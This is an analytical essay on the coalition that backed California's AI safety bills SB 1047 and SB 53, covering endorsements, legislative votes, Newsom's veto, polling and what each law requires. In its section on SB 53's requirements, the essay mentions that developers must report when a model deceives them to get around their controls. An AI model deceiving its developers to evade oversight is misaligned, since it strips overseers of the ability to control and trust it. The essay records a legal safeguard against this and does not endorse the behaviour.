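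Gordon-Levitt may not have needed much persuading to support the bill. According to Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, the actor is a longtime effective altruist, and his wife, Tasha McCauley, voted as an OpenAI board member to remove Sam Altman in 2023. So at least one of the actors promoting the bill came from the circles that critics accused of being behind it.

The Center for AI Safety also took part in the Hollywood campaign. After the veto, reporters who wanted to interview Astin, George, Ruffalo or other performers had to write to an address at the Center. The campaign offered supporters talking points and draft scripts for their videos, so similar phrases in different videos may have had a common source. Alexander thinks Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement.

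It is less clear who recruited SEIU, NOW or Fund Her. Economic Security California Action is a plausible guess for the unions, because its work on incomes and corporate power was closest to theirs, but none of the accounts names it. Wiener, a Democratic senator with his own ties to labor, could also have approached them himself. These groups also talk to one another, so NOW could have decided to write after hearing about the bill from another women's organization.

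The Iron Workers, SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation registered their support while the bill was still before the Legislature. SAG-AFTRA, NOW, Fund Her and the artists wrote to Newsom after both houses had passed it, so whoever recruited them cannot claim that their letters influenced the legislators' votes.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other holdouts

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group with more than 30,000 active donors and members, took a "support if amended" position that was less supportive than it sounded. In its March letter to the Senate committee, EFF (2024) asked Wiener to focus the bill on creating CalCompute, the public computing cluster. This would have kept the part closest to Economic Security California Action's work but removed the safety rules, which were the Action Fund's reason for sponsoring a bill.

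EFF objected to vague language in the March version of the bill, which defined a safety incident partly as a model engaging in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, without explaining either "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". EFF warned that if nobody knew how to comply, only the richest companies would be able to operate. It also opposed criminal penalties for developers whose predictions about their models' safety proved wrong.

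Wiener addressed some of these concerns. By June, the definition no longer contained either phrase, and an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. EFF's lobbyist still asked for changes that month, speaking during the opponents' turn, which briefly confused the committee's chair. The August amendments removed the threat of perjury charges.

EFF also raised an objection about what developers can control, using an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is often an ordinary message with a link to a malicious website, so a model without access to the website can avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. The example applies well to fraud, where the harmful part lies outside the model's answer, but less well to biological weapons, where the instructions themselves could be dangerous and a developer can test whether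 a model provides them.

EFF's privacy objection was harder to answer. The bill would have required cloud companies to collect identifying information about customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years and give them to the state on request. EFF thought the bill didn't make clear enough when officials could demand those records or a model's shutdown, and it feared government control over lawful uses. Oakland Privacy, a local group that opposes surveillance, took the same "support if amended" position. The customer checks remained in the bill that reached Newsom.

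EFF also argued that focusing on future catastrophes drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The 2024 session offers little support for this, because the Legislature passed dozens of other AI bills, including the ones on replicas and deepfakes, while it was debating SB 1047. A few of those bills might have been stronger if legislators had spent less time on catastrophes, but EFF did not point to one.

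Groups that work on the fairness of AI systems mostly stayed out of the debate over SB 1047. Apart from Encode Justice, no organization known mainly for work on algorithmic bias appears on either committee's list, for or against. Such groups were also following AB 2930 that session, which would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination. They may have seen little reason to work on a bill that didn't address discrimination, even though Encode Justice, one of its sponsors, had started in their field.

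Some of the open-source community's objections came from large companies. In a statement quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the AI Alliance, a group led by IBM and Meta that promotes openly available AI, called the bill's requirements technically infeasible. The group argued that the requirements would reduce access to the most advanced work in the field and so defeat the bill's stated purpose.

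Meta had a commercial interest in this argument, but researchers and startups that used its free models could also have lost out. A developer cannot recall a model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it, so a company worried about liability might have stopped releasing its largest models. Wiener tried to reassure these users with the June version of the bill, which reserved one of five seats on the proposed Board of Frontier Models for a member of the open-source community and created a committee to advise on open-source AI.

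### Dean Ball and Scott Alexander on the new allies

After the veto, some disappointed supporters talked about building a larger alliance. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one omnibus AI bill. Ball thought this would be a mistake, and saw the first signs of such an alliance in Encode Justice's work with SAG-AFTRA.

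In a passage that Alexander quoted, Ball wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and that some did not believe in it. He thought they disliked technology, especially AI, and would support anything that hurt the industry. He considered the AI safety movement pro-science and optimistic about technology, and feared that such partners would turn it into "just another generic left-wing cause". He conceded that the strategy might succeed politically.

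Conover's video supports part of Ball's description, and Alexander similarly conceded that SAG-AFTRA's letter made the union sound willing to support almost any bill against AI, even one far from its own concern. But the description doesn't fit all the performers. The artists' letter was about catastrophe, Astin discussed particular features of the bill, and The Verge's source, though sympathetic, said many signers had read it all the way through.

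The actors' motives mattered little for SB 1047 itself, because the text before Newsom was the same whatever their reasons for supporting it. Motives would matter more when the allies had to write the next bill together. Performers might want limits on AI that replaces actors, which many people in the AI safety community would not consider dangerous. If the performers' help depended on those limits, the safety groups would have to decide how much unrelated regulation they could accept.

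Ball proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules, and seeking agreement on each. Alexander doubted that this would satisfy anyone. He replied that Wiener had already weakened the bill considerably, but technology companies had ignored the concessions and predicted ruin for California anyway. He thought Ball needed to show that an even weaker bill would win over some opponents. Alexander's claim about the companies was too sweeping, because Anthropic had become more favorable after the August amendments.

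Alexander also rejected the idea that allies must share a worldview. He wrote that the United States had fought beside socialists in the Second World War without giving up capitalism, and that the AI safety community should take whichever side's deal is better. The wartime comparison addresses the fear of being associated with the wrong people, but it is less helpful on Ball's more practical worry that a movement can change as it takes on its partners' causes.

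Two socialist magazines' reaction to SB 1047 surprised Alexander, who had expected the left to refuse any alliance with people like him because some socialists accused them of exaggerating AI's dangers to make the technology seem more impressive. Jacobin instead presented the fight over the bill as "capitalism versus humanity", with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society groups on the other. Alexander believed the bill had helped by proving that people who feared AI catastrophe would oppose large technology companies.

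Jacobin's article is weak evidence of a change on the left, because its author, Garrison Lovely, is an effective altruist as well as a socialist. Alexander acknowledged this but thought it significant that the magazine had published him. An article in Current Affairs by its editor, Nathan Robinson, is better evidence. Robinson had once dismissed most claims about AI's power as hype from the sort of people who had promoted cryptocurrency. He now feared engineered viruses, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and called safety legislation a "no-brainer", though he said he had changed his mind because of using AI tools himself.

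## Votes, the veto and the polls: did the coalition change legislative or public support?

The actors' union and the women's groups wrote to Governor Newsom in September 2024, after both houses had approved SB 1047. The alliance behind the bill during the legislative votes was therefore smaller, consisting of the three sponsors, other AI safety groups, some small technology firms, two unions and a few community groups. The bill passed every vote, but by narrower margins in August than in the spring.

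### The official count

FastDemocracy reproduces the Legislature's own history of the bill, which records these votes:

| Date (2024) | Body | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
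| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, concurrence vote | 30 | 9 |

Published counts of the last two votes differ. Some accounts give 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, but LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's* reported 41 to 9 on the day of the Assembly vote.

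LAist's figure was probably the one announced on the floor. Assembly members can add their votes after the presiding officer announces a result, as long as they don't change the outcome. CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2024) transcript shows the presiding officer announcing that SB 1150, a minor bill about restoring a former surname after divorce, had passed 41 to 0. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), gives the final vote as 77 to 0. An ordinary bill needs 41 ayes in the 80-seat Assembly, so the early count doesn't mean that SB 1047 barely survived.

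After that count, SB 1047 gained only seven more ayes and seven more noes. Fifteen members never voted, including Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, who were out sick. The other 13 had answered the roll that morning, and most could probably have added a vote later. A bill needs 41 ayes however many members vote, so declining to vote hurts it as much as voting no but doesn't put the member on record against it.

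### Which Democrats held back

Democrats held 62 Assembly seats and Republicans 17, with one vacant. Comparing the names of the 48 members who voted aye with the Assembly's membership shows how the parties divided.

| Assembly, 28 August | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Voted aye | 46 | 2 |
| Attended that day but did not vote aye | 14 | 15 |
| Out sick | 2 | 0 |

The 29 members in the middle row include all 16 who voted no and 13 of the 15 who did not vote. Only 15 of the 29 were Republicans, so at least one Democrat voted no.

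Other votes that day suggest that SB 1047 did worse among Democrats than an ordinary partisan bill. SB 1216, a transportation bill, passed with 54 Democratic votes although all 17 Republicans opposed it, and AB 828, a water bill, got 53 against almost the whole Republican caucus. SB 1047 got eight fewer Democratic votes than SB 1216. It still passed comfortably, but almost a quarter of the Democrats who attended that day didn't vote for it.

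Jacqui Irwin was one of them. She had voted for SB 1047 in the privacy committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. All eight ayes in that committee came from Democrats. Six of them voted aye again in August, Ortega was sick, and Irwin attended but did not support the bill, although Senator Scott Wiener had softened it in the meantime.

Assembly members from technology districts were divided on the bill. Both of San Francisco's members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, voted aye, as did Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto. Evan Low, who represented Cupertino, did not vote aye. Speaker Robert Rivas also voted aye, and his support may have helped in August, when the leadership strongly influenced which bills reached the floor.

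The two Republicans who voted for the bill were Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. Waldron had joined the Democrats on several other bills that day, but Mathis had mostly voted with his party, so his vote was more surprising. LegiScan lists four legislators as the bill's sponsors, all Democrats. The coalition won a little Republican support, but not enough to make the bill bipartisan in practice.

### From one no to nine in the Senate

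Between May and August, Senate votes for SB 1047 fell only from 32 to 30, while votes against rose from one to nine. The number of senators not voting fell from seven to one, which corresponds to most of the increase in opposition.

The most likely explanation is that Republicans who had not voted on the bill in May opposed it in August. The Senate had eight Republicans in May and nine by late August, after Marie Alvarado-Gil left the Democratic Party. The one no vote and seven abstentions in May add up to the first number, and the nine no votes in August match the second. The totals alone cannot prove that the votes split along party lines, but a committee vote fits the same pattern. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records that in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 16 May, five Democrats voted for the bill and the two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote.

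The same thing happened in the Assembly privacy committee in June. LegiScan lists the committee's three Republicans as absent, but Joe Patterson, the vice chair, had questioned Wiener at length that day, so at least in his case "absent" meant that he didn't vote. None of the three voted aye in August.

If this reading is right, the coalition kept nearly all its Democratic votes in the Senate, but the Republicans went from neutral to opposed. Roger Niello, a Republican, had said in April, after hearing Sneha Revanur testify, that he would not vote no. If the August vote followed party lines, he did vote no.

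### Why opposition grew

The amendments made between May and August do not explain the new no votes well. They mostly narrowed the bill, so a senator who disliked regulation had less to object to in August than in May. A few duties became stricter, but those changes would have given anyone who had accepted the May version little reason to oppose the bill.

Organized opposition fits the timing better. The list of opponents more than doubled between the April and June hearings, and the first no vote in any committee came two weeks after the June hearing. The California Chamber of Commerce led much of that opposition, and Republicans had long been the Chamber's natural allies. By August, the large AI developers were also campaigning openly. Tong reported in *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature* that technology companies said the bill could drive AI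 firms out of the state. That claim worried legislators more than a dispute about how to test a model, because it concerned jobs and tax revenue.

Publicity may have independently affected whether Republicans voted. In May, few people outside the field had heard of SB 1047, and a Republican could ignore a bill that was going to pass anyway. By late August it was national news, and not voting would have looked more like a deliberate choice.

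Support grew too late to offset any of this. Most of the unions, actors and women's groups had not yet endorsed the bill when the number of no votes rose.

### The House Democrats

The most damaging opposition came from Wiener's fellow Democrats. In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener objecting to the bill. On 15 August, the day the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee, she and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto it if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, issued a statement the next day calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

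Members of Congress rarely intervene in state bills, but Lofgren and Pelosi both criticized SB 1047. Lofgren argued that the science of testing models for catastrophic risks was too immature to write into law, and that the bill could discourage companies from releasing models openly. She also thought it focused on extreme scenarios and neglected harms AI was already causing, such as disinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Pelosi cited Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that the bill would hurt academics and small companies.

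Encode Justice's early work on biased software should have made the complaint about neglected harms the easiest for it to answer. Sunny Gandhi replied to this criticism that month in his CalMatters op-ed, where he argued that the catastrophic risks were real and blamed the opposition on Google and Meta.

This was a fair reply to anyone who thought the dangers imaginary, but it did less to answer Lofgren's point about testing. If nobody yet knows how to measure a danger reliably, a company cannot be sure what reasonable care requires, even if its promises were sincere. Nathan Calvin's defense of the reasonable-care standard was a better answer, because courts can judge a company by the best practice of its time. Gandhi's attack on the companies also did not explain why Khanna, a progressive who had often criticized them, signed the letter. He may have signed because his district was in Silicon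 Valley, or because he honestly disagreed.

It is hard to say how many votes the House Democrats changed. Fourteen Assembly Democrats did not support SB 1047, compared with six who did not support the transportation bill. Some of that difference may be due to Pelosi and her colleagues, who made it politically easier for Democrats to withhold their votes. But company lobbyists were talking to the same members in the same weeks, and Pelosi did not persuade even the two Assembly members from her own city.

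### What legislators gave as their reasons

Few legislators gave reasons that tied their votes to a particular sponsor. Mathis came closest to a plain explanation. Before the Assembly voted, he said "You have to put guardrails" and that the state had to make sure companies would be "responsible players", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). He didn't credit a sponsor, a union or CalCompute.

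His remark was about how companies behave, which was Economic Security California Action's main theme, rather than about pathogens or power grids. This is weak evidence of the group's influence, because nearly everyone uses the word "guardrails" for AI regulation, and AI safety advocates were making the same argument about companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists most worried about catastrophe, told reporters that week that companies were racing for market share and profit. "We simply can't let them grade their own homework," he said. The bill would still have left developers to run their own tests, though an outside auditor would have checked their compliance.

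Two legislators had been more specific at the earlier hearings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, praised CalCompute and voted for the bill in committee and on the floor. She also defended the safety rules, so she would probably have voted aye without CalCompute. Niello's response to Revanur is the best sign that a sponsor affected a legislator's position, but it led to an abstention at most. Neither legislator cited a union.

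Legislators do not always give their real reasons, and many vote without speaking. A call from SEIU to a Democratic office would not appear in a transcript. The partners' private influence may have been greater than these remarks suggest, but the Chamber's may have been too.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected chiefly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would cover a large model doing something trivial but not a small one making important decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

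Newsom wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts, including Li, to help develop a different approach. The Action Fund had therefore persuaded him that the subject deserved legislation, or he at least found it wise to say that it did.

The argument about size has some merit, as Calvin had conceded. But a bill that covered small models too would have alarmed many more companies. The bill's duties also applied before release, when nobody knows everything a general-purpose model will be used for. A rule based on use would come too late for a model that someone steals, or one that helps a customer design a pathogen.

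Newsom's second objection, taken at face value, was an argument for a wider law, closer to the licensing system that Encode Justice had proposed to Congress in 2023. Opponents of SB 1047 would have fought such a law at least as hard, which is one reason supporters doubted that Newsom gave his real motives in the veto message.

Teri Olle and Scott Alexander both blamed the veto on the industry's political influence and suspected that money played a part. Technology investors had given to Newsom, and he hoped to be a national candidate. But Olle and Alexander had both supported the bill, and they described access and motive without showing that a donor changed Newsom's mind.

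Other evidence is mixed. On 17 September, a week before the artists published their letter, Newsom told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on AI development, especially open-source work. He was therefore leaning against the bill before its most famous supporters publicly backed it. But he also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, including some that technology companies disliked, so he was not simply doing what the industry wanted. He may have thought that, of the AI bills, SB 1047 would cost the state's economy the most and bring voters the least visible benefit.

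The coalition lacked the votes to override the veto, which required two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with 30 votes but the Assembly with only 48. California's Legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years, and it did not try to before the November deadline.

### What the polls asked

The sponsors argued that Newsom had defied the public. Every poll that described SB 1047 as a safety-testing law found a majority in favor, though nearly all of these polls came from groups that wanted it to pass.

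| Who paid for or wrote it | When (2024) | Who answered | What the question stressed | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund (David Binder Research) | May | Californians | Required safety tests | 77% | – |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | Californians | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | Californians | Support for SB 1047 | 65% | 25% |
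| AI Policy Institute | 25–26 August | Californians | Support for SB 1047 | 70% | 13% |
| Economic Security Project (YouGov) | Before the veto | Registered voters nationwide | Support for SB 1047 | 78% | – |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Summer | Californians | A new state agency, fines on startups and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| Supporters and opponents jointly | Summer | Californians | Both sides' descriptions | 62% | 25% |

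The AI Policy Institute is a research group that favors AI regulation. The two sponsors' polls produced the highest figures. David Binder's firm asked about requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, which sounds inexpensive and sensible if the question doesn't mention cost. The Economic Security Project's poll was national, so its 78 percent figure is weak evidence of what Newsom's constituents in California thought.

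The Chamber's question was worse because the Chamber told people that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California. But SB 1047 exempted almost every startup, and the August amendments removed the proposed new office from the bill. Even after hearing only this side, 28 percent supported the bill and about a quarter took no position.

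The gap between 77 and 28 percent shows how easily wording could move people who knew little about the bill. The jointly worded poll is the best guide to opinion because each side could object to the other's language. It found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent opposed. Support was lower than in the sponsors' polls, but it apparently did not depend on hiding the arguments against SB 1047.

### Why the polls cannot show the coalition's effect

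Public support was already high before the campaign had reached many people. The Binder poll found 77 percent in favor of required testing in May, when the bill was little known outside Sacramento and the AI industry, and SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the artists had not yet endorsed it. Most respondents were probably expressing a general wish for companies to test dangerous products, and they would have said much the same if the Action Fund had sponsored the bill alone.

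The AI Policy Institute's three polls appear to show public support rising from 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. Each poll had a margin of error of about five points, so the margin on the difference between any two is about seven. The 11-point increase is therefore probably more than chance, if the institute asked the same question of similar samples each time. Even then, the coalition could not claim credit for all of it, because the amendments, Elon Musk's endorsement and heavy press coverage came in the same weeks, and the largest group of new allies did not join until September.

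The jointly worded poll has a different limit. It tested what people thought of arguments, but the partners were specifically supposed to help by being the ones who made them. A warning about AI might persuade a parent when it comes from a family advocacy group but irritate the same parent when it comes from a billionaire. A poll that varies the description of a bill but not the messenger cannot detect this difference.

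An experiment could test whether knowing who supported SB 1047 changes public support for it. A pollster would give everyone the same neutral summary of the bill, then randomly assign each person to hear that AI researchers supported it, that a youth group did, that an actors' union did, or nothing about its supporters. Comparing support across the groups would measure the effect of naming each supporter. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference, the pollster would need roughly 1,300 people in each group, several times the number needed for a five-point margin of error.

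Even a large effect on public opinion might not have changed the outcome. Polls count a person who vaguely approves of safety testing the same as one who would vote against a governor over it, and very few voters chose candidates on AI policy in 2024, while the companies cared intensely. A partner that could turn mild approval into calls to the governor would have been more useful than one that raised support from 62 percent to 67. The calls Newsom's office received in September show that some supporters cared enough to act, but not how many of them the new partners had brought in.

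## SB 53: the coalition after the veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both bills. For SB 53, a new group called Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor.

### The third sponsor

The people behind Secure AI Project already had ties to the coalition. Nick Beckstead co-founded it after working as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, according to his *About Me* page. His co-founder, Thomas Woodside, had earlier done research at the Center, according to his Georgetown CSET biography, *Thomas Woodside*. Lea-Ann Tratten, a lobbyist for the 2024 campaign, spoke for the group on SB 53 in July 2025.

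Other staff went to Encode, the youth group that had once relied on them for legal and technical detail. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel during the SB 1047 campaign, became Encode's vice president of state affairs and general counsel. Encode's *Nathan Calvin* says he "spearheaded" the Action Fund's work with Wiener and Encode on the earlier bill. CalMatters' *Nathan Calvin* lists his testimony on SB 53 at two hearings in July 2025. Brian McGrail, who had also worked on AI policy at the Action Fund, is now senior policy counsel at Encode, according to Encode's *Brian McGrail*.

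The Action Fund probably left because these people took its state work with them while it concentrated on Washington. The fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* begins with federal money for chip factories, followed by export controls and a registry of advanced chips, most of which a state could not provide. It also lists whistleblower protections, so the fund had no obvious reason to oppose SB 53's aims. Still, neither the fund nor the Center for AI Safety appears among the bill's registered supporters. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described SB 53 in neutral terms and called it a "weaker sequel".

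Opponents had attacked SB 1047 as an effective altruist project. Changing sponsors did little to answer them, because Beckstead had managed grants at Open Philanthropy, the funder at the center of that criticism.

### From April to September

SB 53 originally contained only CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and protection for whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. This version, which had no safety rules, went before the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) in April, and the committee received no timely letters of opposition.

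In a joint letter, the sponsors explained why California needed whistleblower rules specific to AI companies. An engineer who finds a safety hazard in an older industry can usually point to a law the company has broken, and California protects people who report violations. Few such laws covered AI, so an engineer could warn of a serious danger and still have no protection. Confidentiality agreements might also forbid the warning. The sponsors noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels for such reports. They had defended SB 1047 in a similar way, by citing the companies' own promises.

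After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no bill but favored "trust, but verify". In July, Wiener added safety rules to SB 53 that required published safety plans and incident reports.

A July release from Encode AI (2025) presented the new provisions as the working group's recommendations. Sneha Revanur called the bill a "common-sense consensus", and Calvin said it would write the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action also linked the bill to Newsom's commission, but devoted more of her statement to CalCompute.

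The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then strengthened the bill, according to its July analysis (2025). It added independent audits from 2030, giving the small auditing industry time to grow, and required companies to report imminent dangers within 24 hours. It also limited the rules to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September, a week before the final votes. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The definition of catastrophic risk, however, had broadened since July to cover risks that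 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, instead of more than 100.

### What the law requires

SB 53 and SB 1047 dealt with similar dangers, but SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law.

| | SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | SB 53, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Those with revenue above $500 million |
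| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | Not forbidden, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
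| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of computing power, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | A consortium to plan it | A consortium to plan it |

In its framework, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects the model's weights from theft, and uses outside evaluators. The law lets each company set its own standards. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because a demanding framework is easier to violate than a vague one.

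Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million for the cheapest model covered, and more for models that cost more to train. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so a company might fear bad publicity more than the fine. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stated that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI, which had been the most disputed part of SB 1047.

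The incident rules also have a large gap. The July version would have required companies to report any theft of a model's weights. The final version requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a company could discover that a foreign government had copied its best model and have no duty under SB 53 to tell California.

SB 53 requires developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Few laws mention this danger. Large developers must also give the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

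Enforcement depends heavily on people reporting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the Attorney General would have to act on news reports, tips or suspicion. The September amendments made this worse by removing the auditors and leaving outside testers without whistleblower protection. Employees are better protected. SB 53's own protections cover only those who work on critical safety risks, but, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out, existing law already protects any employee who reports a violation, including one of SB 53.

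### Who supported and opposed it

The September committee list has 56 supporters, but Encode appears under three names. Without the duplicates and the three sponsors, 51 remain, compared with 36 for SB 1047 in June 2024.

Of the three unions on the list, SEIU California and the Iron Workers had each appeared on one of the 2024 committee lists, and the California Federation of Labor Unions was new. About ten of the other supporters worked on behalf of children, parents or young people, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Parents Together Action. Tech Oversight California and TechEquity Action added two more critics of the technology industry. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women were not on this list or the 2024 lists.

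Encode had been working with similar groups in the spring and summer of 2025, when Congress considered blocking state AI laws for ten years. Encode says it led five open letters against the proposal, representing more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. The Senate removed the ban from its budget bill shortly before Wiener expanded SB 53. The campaign may have helped the sponsors find new supporters, although some of the child-safety groups already knew Encode from earlier work on social media.

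Oakland Privacy's reason for supporting SB 53 was clearer. The group had wanted amendments to SB 1047 in 2024, but it supported SB 53 from April 2025 because the new bill left out SB 1047's identity checks on cloud customers.

Anthropic was the most valuable new supporter because it would have to obey the law. In its letter to the committee, the company said SB 53 relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also wanted to stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back their safety work. Ari Kagan had made the same argument for SB 1047, but he spoke for a startup that the bill would not have covered.

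The list of opponents shrank from 21 to nine. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association offered to drop their opposition in return for changes. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

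The Chamber and its allies also complained that SB 53 did not cover small developers that could build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The working group had made the same point. But it was an odd complaint from the Chamber, which, in its poll question on SB 1047, had warned voters about fines on small startups.

### The votes

SB 53 did much better than SB 1047 in the Assembly, but no better in the final Senate vote.

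| Vote | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Senate, May | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Full Assembly | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Senate concurrence | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The Senate approved SB 53 unanimously in May 2025, when it still contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The California Legislature (2025) floor analysis lists the Republicans Brian Jones, Kelly Seyarto and Roger Niello among the ayes. When the bill came back in September with rules for companies, eight senators voted no, according to FastDemocracy, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists three more as absent. Senate support for SB 1047 had also fallen over the summer of 2024, even though that bill was becoming milder. SB 53 had become stricter since the first vote, so the new opposition is easier to explain.

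Assembly members seemed more comfortable going on record for SB 53 than they had for SB 1047. The floor analysis recorded an early count of 45 to 7. The final vote was 59 to 7, a gain of 14 ayes and no noes, while SB 1047 had gained seven of each after its early count. SB 53 also passed the 54 votes needed to override a veto, which SB 1047 never reached.

### Why Newsom signed

The best-supported explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 is that its contents differed from SB 1047's. The same two groups had sponsored SB 1047 and had a broad coalition behind them by September 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which let companies set their own safety standards. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that SB 53's enforcement was "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. The Center for AI Safety also thought Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 because it required only transparency.

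But SB 53 does not fit the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, yet SB 53 places its main duties on an even narrower group. It also ignores whether someone uses a model in a high-risk setting. The law addresses these objections only by requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the Legislature should change the definitions. If Newsom had objected mainly to the focus on size, he should have disliked SB 53 as well. He more likely cared about the cost to companies, or about having the law backed by experts he had chosen.

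Those experts made it easier for Newsom to sign. He had appointed the working group, so approving a bill based on its report let him claim that the veto had led to something better. The sponsors understood this. Olle's July statement referred to "Gov. Newsom's AI commission", and Wiener's September release discussed the group at length. But the report influenced the bill's contents less than the sponsors implied, and the working group probably mattered more as political cover. The report recommended independent evaluation, but the Legislature removed the audits. It also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, but SB 53 used one.

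Weaker industry resistance also helped, though much of that was due to the bill's milder text. Anthropic said so in its letter, and the trade associations thanked Wiener for his recent amendments. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* gave more credit to negotiation, noting that Wiener's office had invited companies to work on the bill and that most had accepted the result, especially if it might lead to a federal law. "Supported" overstates the position of companies that mostly stopped fighting the bill, and Meta and OpenAI were still backing political committees that wanted looser AI rules.

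The coalition therefore deserves a more limited share of the credit. Its breadth had not saved SB 1047, so the longer list of supporters is unlikely to be why SB 53 became law. The sponsors' persistence probably mattered more. They had a new bill before the Legislature within months, and when the working group published its report, Wiener could add the recommendations to a bill that had already passed the Senate. Starting a new bill in June would have meant waiting until the next year.

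### CalCompute and audits in 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the first official reports under it are due by 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must report on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblowers' complaints. Both reports will be anonymized, so they may show how often something went wrong but not at which company.

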